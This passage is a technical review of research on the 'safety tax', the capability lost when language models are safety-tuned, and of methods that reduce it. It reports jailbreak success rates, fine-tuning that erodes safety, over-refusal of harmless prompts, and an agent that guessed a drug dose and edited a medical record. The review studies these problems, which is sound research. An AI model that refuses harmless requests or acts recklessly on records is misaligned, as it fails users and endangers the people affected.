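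LIMO-32B is an even clearer counterexample. After tuning with SafeChain, it lost 8 points of accuracy and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%, so the untuned model was better on both measures.

The smaller differences may also be partly noise. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the 10-point drop with SafeChain amounts to three problems, which account for almost half of the drop in average accuracy. The GPQA percentages are consistent with a test of 198 questions, which would give each score a standard error of about 3.5 points. DeepSeek-32B's 1-point loss with SafeChain would then amount to two questions.

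The results also depend on how harm is defined. One of the harmful questions Huang and colleagues discuss is what "the f word" is in Spanish. Many developers would want their model to answer that, so for them a fall in the harm score partly measures over-refusal.

### A result that points the other way

The creators of SafeChain had reported almost no loss from their data. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, took harmful and harmless-looking instructions from an existing safety dataset and had a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, answer each one five times. They kept an instruction only if a classifier judged all five responses safe, which left 40,000 examples. For comparison they made a second dataset, WJ-40K, with the same instructions but with answers from GPT-3.5, which doesn't write out its reasoning. They trained two smaller R1 models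 on each dataset:

| | R1-7B: before | SafeChain | WJ-40K | R1-8B: before | SafeChain | WJ-40K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 81.0 | 79.5 | 75.7 | 74.1 | 74.1 | 69.7 |
| General maths (MATH-500) | 83.4 | 83.6 | 79.4 | 86.6 | 83.2 | 70.0 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 40.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 43.3 | 16.7 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 39.0 | 63.4 | 62.2 | 45.1 | 54.9 | 51.2 |
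| Harder programs (LiveCodeBench) | 39.3 | 39.6 | 14.5 | 40.4 | 40.5 | 17.4 |
| Safe answers to harmful requests (StrongReject) | 36.4 | 53.4 | 95.2 | 46.6 | 62.3 | 98.1 |
| Safe answers to disguised attacks (WildJailbreak) | 49.6 | 61.2 | 96.8 | 48.8 | 62.8 | 97.2 |

After training on SafeChain, most capability scores stayed about the same or improved, though some of the improvements are doubtful. R1-8B solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems, up from 5, while R1-7B fell from 12 to 10. Safety examples don't teach competition maths, so these swings mostly reflect how unreliable a single run on 30 problems is. Training on either SafeChain or GPT-3.5's plain safe answers also raised R1-7B's HumanEval score by more than 20 points. Since the plain answers worked as well as SafeChain's, the most likely explanation is that the original model often failed the test because of formatting.

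Huang and colleagues' findings contradict this paper less than they claim. Their DeepSeek-32B is also an R1 model, and SafeChain lowered its GPQA score by only 1 point and its harmful answers by only 8.6 points. Both papers therefore found that SafeChain does little harm to R1 models' capabilities and makes them only somewhat safer. The larger losses were in s1.1-32B and LIMO-32B, which had learned to reason from different data. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety data does less damage when it resembles a model's earlier training.

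In the table, R1-7B still answered 47% of the StrongReject requests unsafely after training with SafeChain. If the floor is 90% safe answers, both models fail it after training with SafeChain and pass it after training with WJ-40K. But WJ-40K lowers their LiveCodeBench accuracy by 23 to 25 points. The results don't show that SafeChain avoids this loss, because the two datasets took the models to very different levels of safety.

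An average over benchmarks can hide such losses. With WJ-40K, R1-7B's average over six capability tests (the five in the table and MBPP, another programming test) fell by only 1.3 points, because the gains on short programs offset most of the sharp drop on harder ones.

### Agents that use tools

In chat, safety mostly means refusing harmful requests. An agent, a model that acts through tools such as email or a database, can also do harm while carrying out a legitimate request. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) studied agent safety with ToolEmu, a set of 144 multi-step tasks in which one language model simulates the tools and another gives the agent separate scores from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness.

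In one task, the user asks the model to increase a patient's metformin dose but doesn't give the new dose. Before safety training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg and changed the medical record, which scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked what the dose should be, which scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. The helpfulness score fell, although few doctors would consider the second response less helpful.

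Plaut had 27 models attempt every task and built preference pairs from attempts whose scores differed by at least 2. Plaut then used DPO and low-rank adapters to tune four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models were tuned for safety alone, for helpfulness alone, for one after the other in both orders, or for the average of the two. Plaut used half of the tasks for training and half for testing. To guard against models merely learning one judge's quirks, Plaut tested each model with a different judge from the one that scored its training data.

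The plan had been to see whether helpfulness training would make safe models unsafe, but none of the four was safe on these tasks to begin with. They tended to act at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Plaut therefore trained them for safety first and for helpfulness second, and measured how much of the safety gain survived:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

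Each S is the average safety score after the training named below it. If safety training alone gave a score of 2.5, helpfulness training alone 1.5, and the two in sequence 2.3, persistence would be 80%. Persistence averaged 84% across the four models at both KL penalties tested, and individual models ranged from 64% to 105%.

When helpfulness training came first, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain remained after safety training. The models ended up near the safe end in either order. This roughly matches the theory behind SACPO, in which the order of two tuning steps makes no difference. Another possible explanation, which Plaut considers unlikely but can't rule out, is that the helpfulness training was weak.

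Across all the tuned models, gains in safety and losses in helpfulness lay close to a straight line, which accounts for 77% of the variation in either one (R² = 0.77). Training for both safety and helpfulness at once only produced another point on the same line.

The training data contained attempts that did well on both safety and helpfulness, so this is weaker evidence for a trade-off than it looks. An agent that looks up the missing information and then acts on it typically scores 3 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. GPT-5.1, one of the models that supplied attempts, averaged 2.51 for safety and 2.60 for helpfulness, compared with 1.39 and 2.25 for Llama 3.1 8B. Across all the training data, the two scores were almost unrelated (R² = 0.01).

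Plaut leaves open why joint training didn't pick up these better strategies. The possible reasons include a limitation of DPO, a real conflict between the aims, and a lack of data, since there were far fewer preference pairs for joint training than for either aim alone. The rule for selecting the pairs suggests a more specific reason. For joint training, the *average* of the two scores had to differ by at least 2. The highest possible average is 3, so the rejected attempt could average at most 1:

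| Typical attempt | Safety | Helpfulness | Average | Could a perfect attempt beat it in the joint data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses outright | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | No |
| Completes the task recklessly | 0–1 | 3 | 1.5–2 | No |
| Acts recklessly and fails | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–1.5 | Yes, if the average is 1 or less |

The joint data therefore trained the models to prefer safe, competent work over unsafe, incompetent work, but not over refusing or over completing the task unsafely. A model would need those last two comparisons to move off the trade-off line. Lowering the required difference to 1 would add both to the data and provide more pairs, so it would be an easy way to test whether the trade-off persists.

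Even without that problem, the line would describe only four fairly small models on one benchmark. GPT-5.1's scores show that an agent can do well on both measures, but they don't show that a model with 8 billion parameters can.

### Newer and larger models

The loss of safety that often comes with better reasoning also appears in more recent models. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested Qwen3, which lets users switch reasoning on or off. Both modes use the same parameters, so differences in training can't explain the results.

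| Qwen3 model size | Unsafe answers, reasoning off | Unsafe answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The increase is statistically significant for the three smaller models. It is far smaller than the rise from 16.7% to 60.4% that came with training s1.1-32B to reason, so most of that rise probably came from the training and not from thinking before answering.

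Latif and colleagues also followed OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, through its stages of training. On one safety test, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, compared with 3.9% for the finished ordinary assistant and 7.6% for the finished reasoning model. The ordinary assistant's rate was 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, and later stages raised it slightly. The assistant and the reasoning model learned from different data, so the difference between them isn't necessarily due to reasoning.

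Several recent methods report little or no loss of capability. Latif and colleagues made VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, significantly safer with only 30 training prompts, while keeping most of its accuracy on a maths test. However, the same language model judged safety in training and in the final evaluation, so the safety gain may be overstated. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports a good balance of safety and reasoning across the Qwen3 family. On the smallest model, its method gave better safety than a standard reinforcement learning method, with comparable reasoning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) moves part of the safety work into pre-training by adding synthetic data, and finds only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

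These results show that large losses aren't inevitable, but they probably understate the typical loss, because researchers who propose a method have a strong incentive to publish the settings in which it works well.

For larger models, most of the evidence comes from comparing finished models. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 models with 3 to 235 billion parameters, and the three safest were all reasoning models: GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and an 80-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. The paper attributes their safety to their ability to reason and reflect. That may be right, but their developers may also have put more effort into safety. In *aiXamine* (2026), scores rose with size up to about 4 billion parameters, and the balance between safety and usefulness depended mainly on how the developer had tuned the model. These comparisons show that a capable model can also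 be safe, but they don't measure how much more capable it would have been without safety tuning.

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) found no study that directly measures how the burden of reaching a fixed safety target changes as models grow. The closest studies mostly cover two to five model sizes, and many stop at 70 billion parameters. Canale ran a pilot study on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, measuring the burden as training compute. The compute needed to correct risky attitudes the models stated grew roughly as the 0.48th power of model size, so a model 100 times as large needed about 9 times as much. The compute needed to correct false answers barely changed with model size.

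If that pattern held, safety training would take up a shrinking share of a developer's budget. But the growth was faster among the larger models, and the pilot's results were unclear for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The pilot also measured effort rather than lost capability, so it doesn't show whether the gains that Bai and colleagues saw in large models would continue.

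### What a drop reveals about the frontier

The safety tax is usually calculated by subtracting a model's score after safety tuning from an earlier score. *SAVeR²* (2026) starts from the model's reasoning performance just before safety tuning, and counts no tax if performance doesn't fall. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) starts from the pre-trained model's score, before any tuning.

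Whether a safety-tuned model shows a loss or a gain in accuracy can depend on the baseline. After training with SafeChain, s1.1-32B was 7 points less accurate than before safety tuning, but 16 points more accurate than the Qwen model it was built from. The 7-point loss is the relevant figure for a developer deciding whether to add safety tuning, and the 16-point gain for someone choosing between the finished model and the Qwen model.

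Neither number gives the loss that a safety floor makes necessary. Let F(s) be the highest capability of any model that the developer could train, with the available data and computing, whose safety is at least s. As a curve, F is the Pareto frontier. If the starting model has safety s₀ and capability c₀, and the tuned model has s₁ and c₁, the measured drop splits into three parts:

$$c_0 - c_1 = \big[F(s_0) - F(s_1)\big] + \big[F(s_1) - c_1\big] - \big[F(s_0) - c_0\big]$$

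The first bracket is the necessary loss from moving to the safer level. The second is the tuned model's distance below the frontier, which better training could recover. The third is the starting model's distance below the frontier, which makes the measured drop smaller. An experiment with one model before and after tuning measures only the total.

If the starting model is already on the frontier, the third bracket is zero and the measured drop is an upper limit on the necessary loss. Otherwise the drop can be higher or lower than that loss. In the Falcon experiment, IPO and robust DPO produced practically the same safety but differed by 11 points in following instructions, so at least 11 points of the drop under IPO were avoidable. In Bai and colleagues' work, by contrast, large models gained from tuning. A raw pre-trained model hasn't learned to act as an assistant and is far below the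 frontier on capability tests, so tuning can raise its scores even if the safety part of the training does some harm.

For s1.1-32B, the unavoidable loss of accuracy on these tests may be close to zero. A system that sent harmful questions to the DirectRefusal version and everything else to the original s1.1-32B would, with perfect sorting, keep the average accuracy of 63.40 and give harmful answers only 0.8% of the time. Sorting would be easy here because maths problems look nothing like requests for help with a crime. A single ideal model could do the same, since its policy can treat each prompt differently. The 31-point loss therefore came from side effects of the training rather than a conflict between accuracy and safety.

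Safety and performance conflict on prompts like the one about the locked phone, which maths benchmarks leave out. Any loss that safety makes unavoidable is therefore more likely to appear in vaguer answers or extra refusals on borderline requests than in maths scores. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety, user preferences and task performance together before assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

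Canale defines capability cost as the capability lost in bringing a model to a fixed safety target, which is a more useful definition for a developer with a minimum safety requirement. To estimate it, the developer trains copies of the same starting model with several methods, each at several strengths, and compares the most capable result at the target with the starting model. Trying another method can raise the best known result but never lower it, because earlier results remain achievable.

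R1-7B shows how far a single experiment is from such an estimate. If at least 90% of answers must be safe, only WJ-40K of the two datasets qualifies, and training on it leaves LiveCodeBench accuracy at 14.5%. A developer can be fairly sure of getting that much accuracy, but it makes sense to find out what in the training caused the 25-point loss before accepting it.

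## Why the loss arises and how training can reduce it

Researchers have proposed three main reasons why safety tuning makes models less capable. First, safety and general ability share parameters, so an update that makes refusals more likely may also change how the model does maths. Second, safety data tends to come from people or another model, and training on it may pull a model away from its own way of reasoning. Third, short and uniform refusals may teach a model to stop early, even on questions that need long reasoning. All three are side effects of training, so a developer could in principle avoid them without giving up any safety.

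### Conflict on shared prompts

One theory leaves side effects out and looks only at direct conflicts in the data. Chen and colleagues consider a developer who tunes a safe model for a new task, with a penalty of weight λ to keep it safe. They define the capability gap as the tuned model's loss on the task data minus the lowest possible loss, and prove that it is at most

$$\lambda \sum_{x \text{ in both datasets}} \hat{D}(x)\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat{\mu}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\mu_f(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

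D̂(x) is the share of the safety data with prompt x, μ̂ describes the responses in the safety data, and μ_f describes those in the task data. The bound grows with the penalty, the overlap between the safety and task prompts, and how much the responses to shared prompts differ.

Suppose both datasets consist only of the question about the locked phone. The task data gives a full answer 90% of the time and a refusal 10% of the time, and the safety data does the reverse. An ideal model trained on both learns a weighted mixture:

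| λ | Full answers | Capability gap | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.37 | 1.76 |
| 9 | 18% | 1.24 | 15.82 |

The gap here can't exceed 1.76, however large the penalty, but the bound keeps growing as the penalty increases. An upper bound also doesn't show that any loss has to occur.

The matching bound on the safety gap has a term that shrinks as 1/λ. It also has terms for the difference between the developer's safety data and the data that originally made the model safe, and no penalty can remove those terms.

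The theory assumes that the model can learn the right responses to every prompt and that log-probabilities are bounded. As printed, the second assumption sets only an upper limit, which always holds because no probability exceeds 1, but the proof of the safety bound also needs a lower limit. Among the 512-token responses discussed earlier, the least likely has a log-probability below −5,300, so the term that shrinks as λ grows would be more than 10,000/λ, which is too large to be informative.

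If the datasets share no prompts, the capability bound is zero at any penalty, because the model can treat each dataset separately. Harmful questions don't appear among maths problems, so the theory predicts that DirectRefusal won't reduce maths ability, but in practice it caused a large loss. The theory assumes that the model can learn every response, which rules out the side effects that probably caused that loss.

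In the experiments on Llama-2-7B, tuning on code edits left a smaller capability gap than tuning on Alpaca, whose general instructions resemble the Orca instructions used as substitute safety data. This fits the idea of overlap, but the theorem requires identical prompts, and these were only similar. Substitute safety data also worked better when its answers came from GPT-4, as Orca's did, than when they came from an older model.

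Chen and colleagues also analyse a developer who uses no safety data and keeps the parameters within a distance ε of the safe model's. The safety gap then grows by at most ε times a constant that measures how sharply the safety loss can change nearby. Their bound on the capability gap gives an improvement that depends on the task gradient but not on ε. That can't hold when ε is tiny, because such small parameter changes can barely improve the model. In the experiments, this approach kept the safety gap small but limited how well the model learned the task more than the penalty did.

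### Safety and capability as directions

Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, offers a theory of the interference itself. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, or points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that one direction in this space corresponds to safety and another to a given capability. Tuning moves the point by at most a distance B, which stands in for the KL penalty, and the gain on either aim is the distance moved in its direction. If the angle between the two directions is α, the largest safety gain for a given change in capability is

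$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C \cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\,\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}$$

With an angle of 60° and a B of 1, safety can rise by sin 60°, or about 0.87, if capability stays fixed. Moving straight in the safety direction instead raises safety by 1. It also raises capability by 0.5, because directions less than 90° apart point partly the same way.

Young defines the tax rate as the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the capability directions. For one capability this is cos²α. With B still at 1, the formula gives:

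| Angle | Tax rate | Safety gain with capability unchanged | Capability change at the largest safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.87 | +0.5 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 0.87 | −0.5 |
| 180° | 1 | 0 | −1 |

At an angle of 0°, Young's formula reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together. The hardest case is 180°, where ΔS = −ΔC, but the tax rate is the same at both angles because squaring removes the sign. Young instead treats angles near 0° as the hardest case, where any safety gain loses nearly as much capability. A corollary in the paper does allow for a "negative tax", in which better capability helps safety, but Young doesn't take it into account when discussing angle zero. The tax rate correctly determines how much safety a developer can gain while holding capability fixed, but a developer can't use it to predict whether ordinary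 safety tuning will raise or lower capability.

Young also expects some of the tax to shrink as models get wider. If m unrelated capabilities point in random directions in d dimensions, they add about m/d to the tax rate, so 100 of them in 4,096 dimensions add about 0.024. The part of the tax due to overlap that comes from the tasks themselves would remain.

The paper has no experiments, and Young doesn't count its fit with earlier results as evidence, because any theory with an adjustable degree of conflict would fit them. Its four predictions are untested:

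- Tax rates measured before safety tuning will match the order in which capabilities decline.
- In larger models, the tax on arithmetic and translation will shrink, while the tax on persuasive writing and chemistry will level off.
- Averaging each block of layers in its own proportion, as Lin and colleagues did, will help most when the angles vary between layers.
- If a capability pulls two safety aims in opposite directions, holding it fixed will make it easier to improve both.

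The first prediction is unlikely to succeed unless the angles are signed. The last prediction can't be right about the best achievable gains, because holding a capability fixed only removes options. It seems to hold in the theory because Young divides each safety gain by the largest gain still possible under the restriction.

### Updates that avoid general abilities

Null-space constrained policy optimisation (NSPO), the method of Niu and colleagues, tries to make safety updates that leave general tasks alone:

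1. Run 1,000 examples of common sense, maths and code through the model, and record the inputs that reach each weight matrix.
2. Find the directions that these inputs hardly use.
3. Train the model for safety, and before each update remove every part of the gradient that lies outside those directions.

For example, suppose a unit in the network has weights (2, 1) and receives the input (1, 0) for maths questions and (1, 1) for harmful questions. Its outputs are 2 and 3. Changing the weights by (−1, −1) lowers the output on harmful questions to 1 but also halves the output on maths questions to 1. NSPO would keep only the (0, −1) part of that update, which lowers the harmful output to 2 and leaves the maths output at 2.

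The training uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. A safety classifier supplies the scores. NSPO has no KL penalty, since that would pull the model back towards a less safe reference model. These are some of the results for Llama-3-8B, where the first two columns show how often the model gave a harmful answer:

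| | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | School maths | Knowledge (MMLU) | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 7.5% | 34.2% | 75.4 | 63.8 | 96.2 |
| DPO on safety labels | 5.7% | 14.8% | 62.6 | 57.8 | 93.6 |
| BFPO | 4.2% | 29.7% | 78.3 | 64.0 | 97.2 |
| NSPO | 0.2% | 16.8% | 76.4 | 63.6 | 93.2 |

NSPO kept 14 points more maths accuracy than DPO at a fairly similar level of safety. BFPO was slightly more capable than NSPO but less safe on both tests. On Qwen2.5-7B, NSPO lowered the share of harmful responses from 13.8% to 0.5% on HarmBench and from 41.9% to 19.5% on SORRY-Bench, and none of seven capability scores fell by more than 0.1 points.

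Some of the baselines look weak. Safe RLHF raised Llama's harmful share on HarmBench from 7.5% to 41.3% and cut its maths accuracy to 51.7, so its training evidently went wrong. Niu and colleagues' comparison of NSPO with plain GRPO is a better test. Without a KL penalty, GRPO made the models safe but less capable, while adding the penalty preserved their capability but left them much less safe. NSPO did well on both safety and capability, but the researchers report only one strength of KL penalty, and GRPO with a weaker one might have come closer to NSPO's results. None of their 14 benchmarks measures over-refusal.

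In NSPO, recording a larger number of general examples leaves fewer unused directions, which protects capability better but makes the model less safe. The cut-off for counting a direction as "hardly used" has a similar effect, so the developer still has to tune it against the safety floor. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* uses a related projection, but it uses the gradients of a few reference tasks to find the directions to protect, and updates those directions periodically as the model changes.

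### Training only a small adapter

Low-rank adapters are a simpler way to limit interference. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank 8 has about 66,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained three models on 4,000 attack prompts with safe responses, either through adapters or by changing all the parameters. They also tried changing all the parameters with 12,000 general examples mixed in. The table shows the share of WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded and accuracy on MATH-500:

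| | Qwen2.5-7B: attacks | Maths | Llama-3.1-8B: attacks | Maths | Mistral-7B: attacks | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40.1% | 71.2 | 18.3% | 45.8 | 56.7% | 10.0 |
| All parameters, safety data | 0.05% | 60.4 | 0.05% | 32.6 | 0% | 0.4 |
| All parameters, mixed data | 16.3% | 61.4 | 15.3% | 42.0 | 29.4% | 14.4 |
| Adapters, safety data | 7.8% | 70.2 | 0.45% | 45.6 | 7.2% | 12.6 |

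Llama provides the fairest comparison, because both kinds of training on safety data stopped nearly all attacks. Its maths score fell by 13 points when training changed all the parameters, and by 0.2 with adapters. On Qwen and Mistral, the adapters let more attacks through, so some of their advantage may come from reaching a lower level of safety. Mistral's knowledge score also fell with adapters, from 56.8 to 53.4.

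Adapters don't guarantee a safe model. With DPO instead of supervised training, 29.4% of attacks on Qwen and 40% of those on Mistral still succeeded.

Developers often find new attacks after tuning, so Mou and colleagues also added training data in three rounds, each with new types of attack. With adapters, the share of successful attacks on Llama fell to 10.8% after the first round, 5.8% after the second and 1.5% after the third, and its knowledge score fell by less than a point. Changing all the parameters with DPO left 8.7% of attacks successful and lowered the knowledge score by 10 points, but the training method also differed, so the use of adapters may not explain the whole difference.

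Mou and colleagues explain the results geometrically, by comparing the main directions of each safety update with those of the original weights on a scale where 0 means perpendicular. Adapters typically scored below 0.1 and full training generally above 0.4. Random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would also score below 0.1, so the adapters' low scores are weaker evidence than the high scores for full training, which show that those updates reused directions the model already relied on. Adapters trained on finance or code overlapped more with the original weights than safety adapters did, and lowered general performance more. However, very low ranks hurt performance slightly more, which doesn't fit the explanation because a smaller adapter should interfere less.

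### Safety data in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, change the training data instead of the update. They have the model restate each piece of safety reasoning and each answer in its own words. They keep the original text if the rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or if the model comments on the task instead of doing it. They then train on the resulting data as usual.

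They tested the method, DGR, on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B. Before safety tuning, s1.1-7B had an average reasoning accuracy of 57.8, and 38.3% of its responses to harmful prompts were safe. Besides DirectRefusal, they used STAR-1, which contains deliberate reasoning about safety policies, and R1-ACT, whose reasoning always follows the same three steps.

| Safety data | Reasoning: original data | Reasoning: rewritten data | Safe responses: original data | Safe responses: rewritten data |
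|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4% | 98.4% |

With R1-ACT, rewriting doubled reasoning accuracy at equal safety. But on another set of 1,000 prompts, both R1-ACT models gave harmful answers about 40% of the time, so whether they meet a safety minimum depends heavily on the test. Rewriting also left every model at least 9 points below its original accuracy. On s1.1-32B, rewriting DirectRefusal raised reasoning accuracy from 47.0 to 60.1, compared with 68.4 before safety tuning. It also lowered the share of safe responses to WildJailbreak from 91.6% to 82.0%, so a developer who requires 90% on that test couldn't use the more capable model.

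Xie and colleagues then increased the number of original examples from 100 to 600, and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. When they kept the total at 600 and increased the rewritten share from 0% to 100%, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. Both trends are strong, but 600 original examples gave 16.4% in one experiment and 29.0% in the other, so individual runs may vary a lot.

They also found that the less accurate models wrote maths answers less like the original model's. They conclude that a shift away from the model's own distribution is a primary cause of the loss. This measurement can't establish the cause, because it compares answers written after training, and a model that has lost its ability to reason will write different answers whatever caused the loss.

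### Reinforcement learning on safety and reasoning together

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from responses it has written itself, so most of the training text is already in its own style. *SAVeR²* combines this with a gradient projection:

1. Train a reasoning model briefly on 100 examples of safety reasoning.
2. Select prompts of moderate difficulty for that model.
3. Train with GRPO on harmful prompts and general reasoning problems together.
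4. Whenever the safety gradient opposes the reasoning gradient, remove the opposing part.

For harmful prompts, training uses four rewards, based on whether the reasoning assesses the danger, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether the answer is consistent with the reasoning, and whether the answer offers useful alternatives. The paper calls these rewards verifiable, but they depend on GPT-4o's grading, so they are less certain than rewards from a program that checks maths answers.

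The projection in step 4 is

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\, g_s\cdot g_r)}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r$$

where g_s and g_r are the safety and reasoning gradients. If g_s is (−1, 2) and g_r is (1, 0), the corrected safety gradient is (0, 2). The guarantee covers only the first-order effect of each update, and the paper bounds the remaining loss by a sum that grows with the squared step sizes. The method also drops the reasoning examples that conflict most with safety, so that more of the safety gradient survives. Those examples may be the ones that most need protection.

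The table shows the average of eight safety scores and of five capability scores for three smaller models made from DeepSeek-R1:

| | 1.5B: safety | Capability | 7B: safety | Capability | 14B: safety | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 31.0 | 45.9 | 44.0 | 65.5 | 60.8 | 73.4 |
| GRPO with one safety reward | 79.2 | 44.2 | 78.7 | 61.8 | 82.1 | 72.5 |
| SAVeR² | 82.7 | 47.4 | 92.8 | 64.8 | 94.3 | 73.8 |

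Two of the eight safety scores depend on how well the reasoning identifies the danger, which SAVeR² rewards directly. Without those two, SAVeR²'s lead over GRPO on the 7B model shrinks from 14 points to less than 4. Plain GRPO lost only 1 to 4 points of capability, far less than other models lost after supervised training on DirectRefusal. The paper reports a safety score of 65.8 for the untuned 14B model, but that model's eight safety scores average 60.8.

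Removing the projection lowered the 7B model's MATH-500 accuracy from 93.1 to 90.6 and its LiveCodeBench accuracy from 33.7 to 32.5. Removing the general reasoning data lowered maths accuracy by the same amount and code accuracy further, to 30.1. Most of these differences are small enough to be partly noise, so the results don't show that the projection matters more than including reasoning problems. Even with both, the 7B model's LiveCodeBench accuracy was 6 points lower than before safety tuning, which isn't visible in the average.

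The larger loss was in over-refusal. The version whose safety scores match those in the table refused an average of 48% of harmless prompts across three tests, up from 5% before tuning. Adding harmless prompts to the training lowered this rate to 22%, which is still a substantial loss, and lowered average safety on two tests from 99.0% to 96.1%.

When applied to the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, the method also raised a combined score for safe answers and sound safety reasoning from 47.1 to 78.4, while the MMLU knowledge score fell from 86.6 to 85.3. This is encouraging evidence at a large scale, though one knowledge test is weak evidence of how well the model still reasons.

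### Keeping a model safe during later tuning

A company may also let customers tune a safe model on their own data, which can make the model less safe. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the projection in the other direction, removing the part of the customer's *task* gradient that opposes the safety gradient. It computes the safety gradient from 100 trusted examples, using the KL divergence from the original model's responses.

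They tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples, most of them from a sentiment task and the rest harmful:

| | Harmful answers: 5% harmful data | Harmful answers: 25% harmful data | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning | 34.9% | 53.8% | 94.3% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 3.1% | 37.5% | 94.2% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.2% | 93.7% |

When little of the customer's data is harmful, mixing in safety examples works as well as SafeGrad. SafeGrad does better when more of it is harmful, but loses about half a point of task accuracy. The two methods use different safety losses, so the comparison doesn't show how much of SafeGrad's advantage comes from the projection.

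The two gradients conflicted only when the data contained harmful examples. Their cosine similarity was 0.02 with clean data, −0.05 with 25% harmful data and −0.16 when all of it was harmful. Simple gradient conflict therefore can't explain why models sometimes become less safe after tuning on harmless data. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proposes that the path of training can curve into directions that safety depends on, even if it starts outside them. Under the paper's geometric conditions, the drift grows with the square of training time and the damage to safety with the fourth power, so training for twice as long could multiply the damage by 16.

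Another approach is to freeze the weights that matter most for safety. In ordinary coordinates, safety may depend a little on very many weights. WSR-Tune, the method in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026), therefore rewrites the weights in coordinates based on the main directions of the inputs that harmful prompts produce at each layer. It then freezes the 10% of coefficients to which the safety loss is most sensitive and trains only the rest.

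Llama-2-7B-Chat was tuned on school maths. After ordinary tuning, 20.8% of attacks succeeded and maths accuracy was 41.2%. With WSR-Tune, the figures were 6.9% and 39.0%. WSR-Tune did better on both measures than mixing in safety examples, which gave 13.6% and 38.4%. But freezing important weights in the ordinary coordinates gave 9.2% and 40.4%, achieving most of the safety gain with a smaller loss of accuracy. In this experiment, choosing what to freeze mattered much more than changing the coordinates. The improvement also varies by model. On Gemma-2-9B, successful attacks fell only from 5.4% to 5.0%, and maths accuracy rose by about a point.

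### Which causes the results support

The direction of an update seems to affect capability loss more than its size does. NSPO moved the parameters further than GRPO did, and adapters changed the weights more than full training did in most layers, yet NSPO and adapters preserved more capability. Adapters also changed the model's internal states less on harmless prompts and more on attacks, which is what safety training should do. Together with the GRPO comparison, this is good evidence that updates cause part of the loss by interfering with general abilities.

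Excessive refusal explains another part of the loss. When Mou and colleagues trained all of Llama's parameters on safety data alone, its MMLU score fell from 54.5 to 9.3. Random guessing on four-option questions would score about 25, so forgetting alone can't explain the drop. The researchers examined the model's responses and found that it often refused harmless requests.

Xie and colleagues found the same habit in s1.1-7B. Before safety tuning, it refused none of XSTest's harmless prompts. After training on 1,000 DirectRefusal examples, it refused about half of them. Training on just 10 examples had almost the same effect, and raised its share of safe responses from 38% to 89%. A model can't learn much about harm from 10 examples, so they probably triggered a way of refusing that it already had. The full R1-ACT data includes harmless prompts with answers, and a model trained on it refused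 only 19% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 56% after training on 10 harmful examples from the same set. *EvalSafetyGap* reviews evidence that some tuning changes refusals more readily than knowledge or reasoning, but cautions that this doesn't make safety as a whole a separate filter on top of the model.

The evidence on unfamiliar writing is harder to interpret, because rewriting a fixed refusal also makes it more varied and may make it longer. The gains from rewriting were largest for DirectRefusal and R1-ACT, which repeat a fixed pattern, and only 3 points for STAR-1. If unfamiliar style were the main problem, STAR-1 should have improved more, since other models wrote that data too. The repeated patterns may therefore cause more of the loss than the unfamiliar style does.

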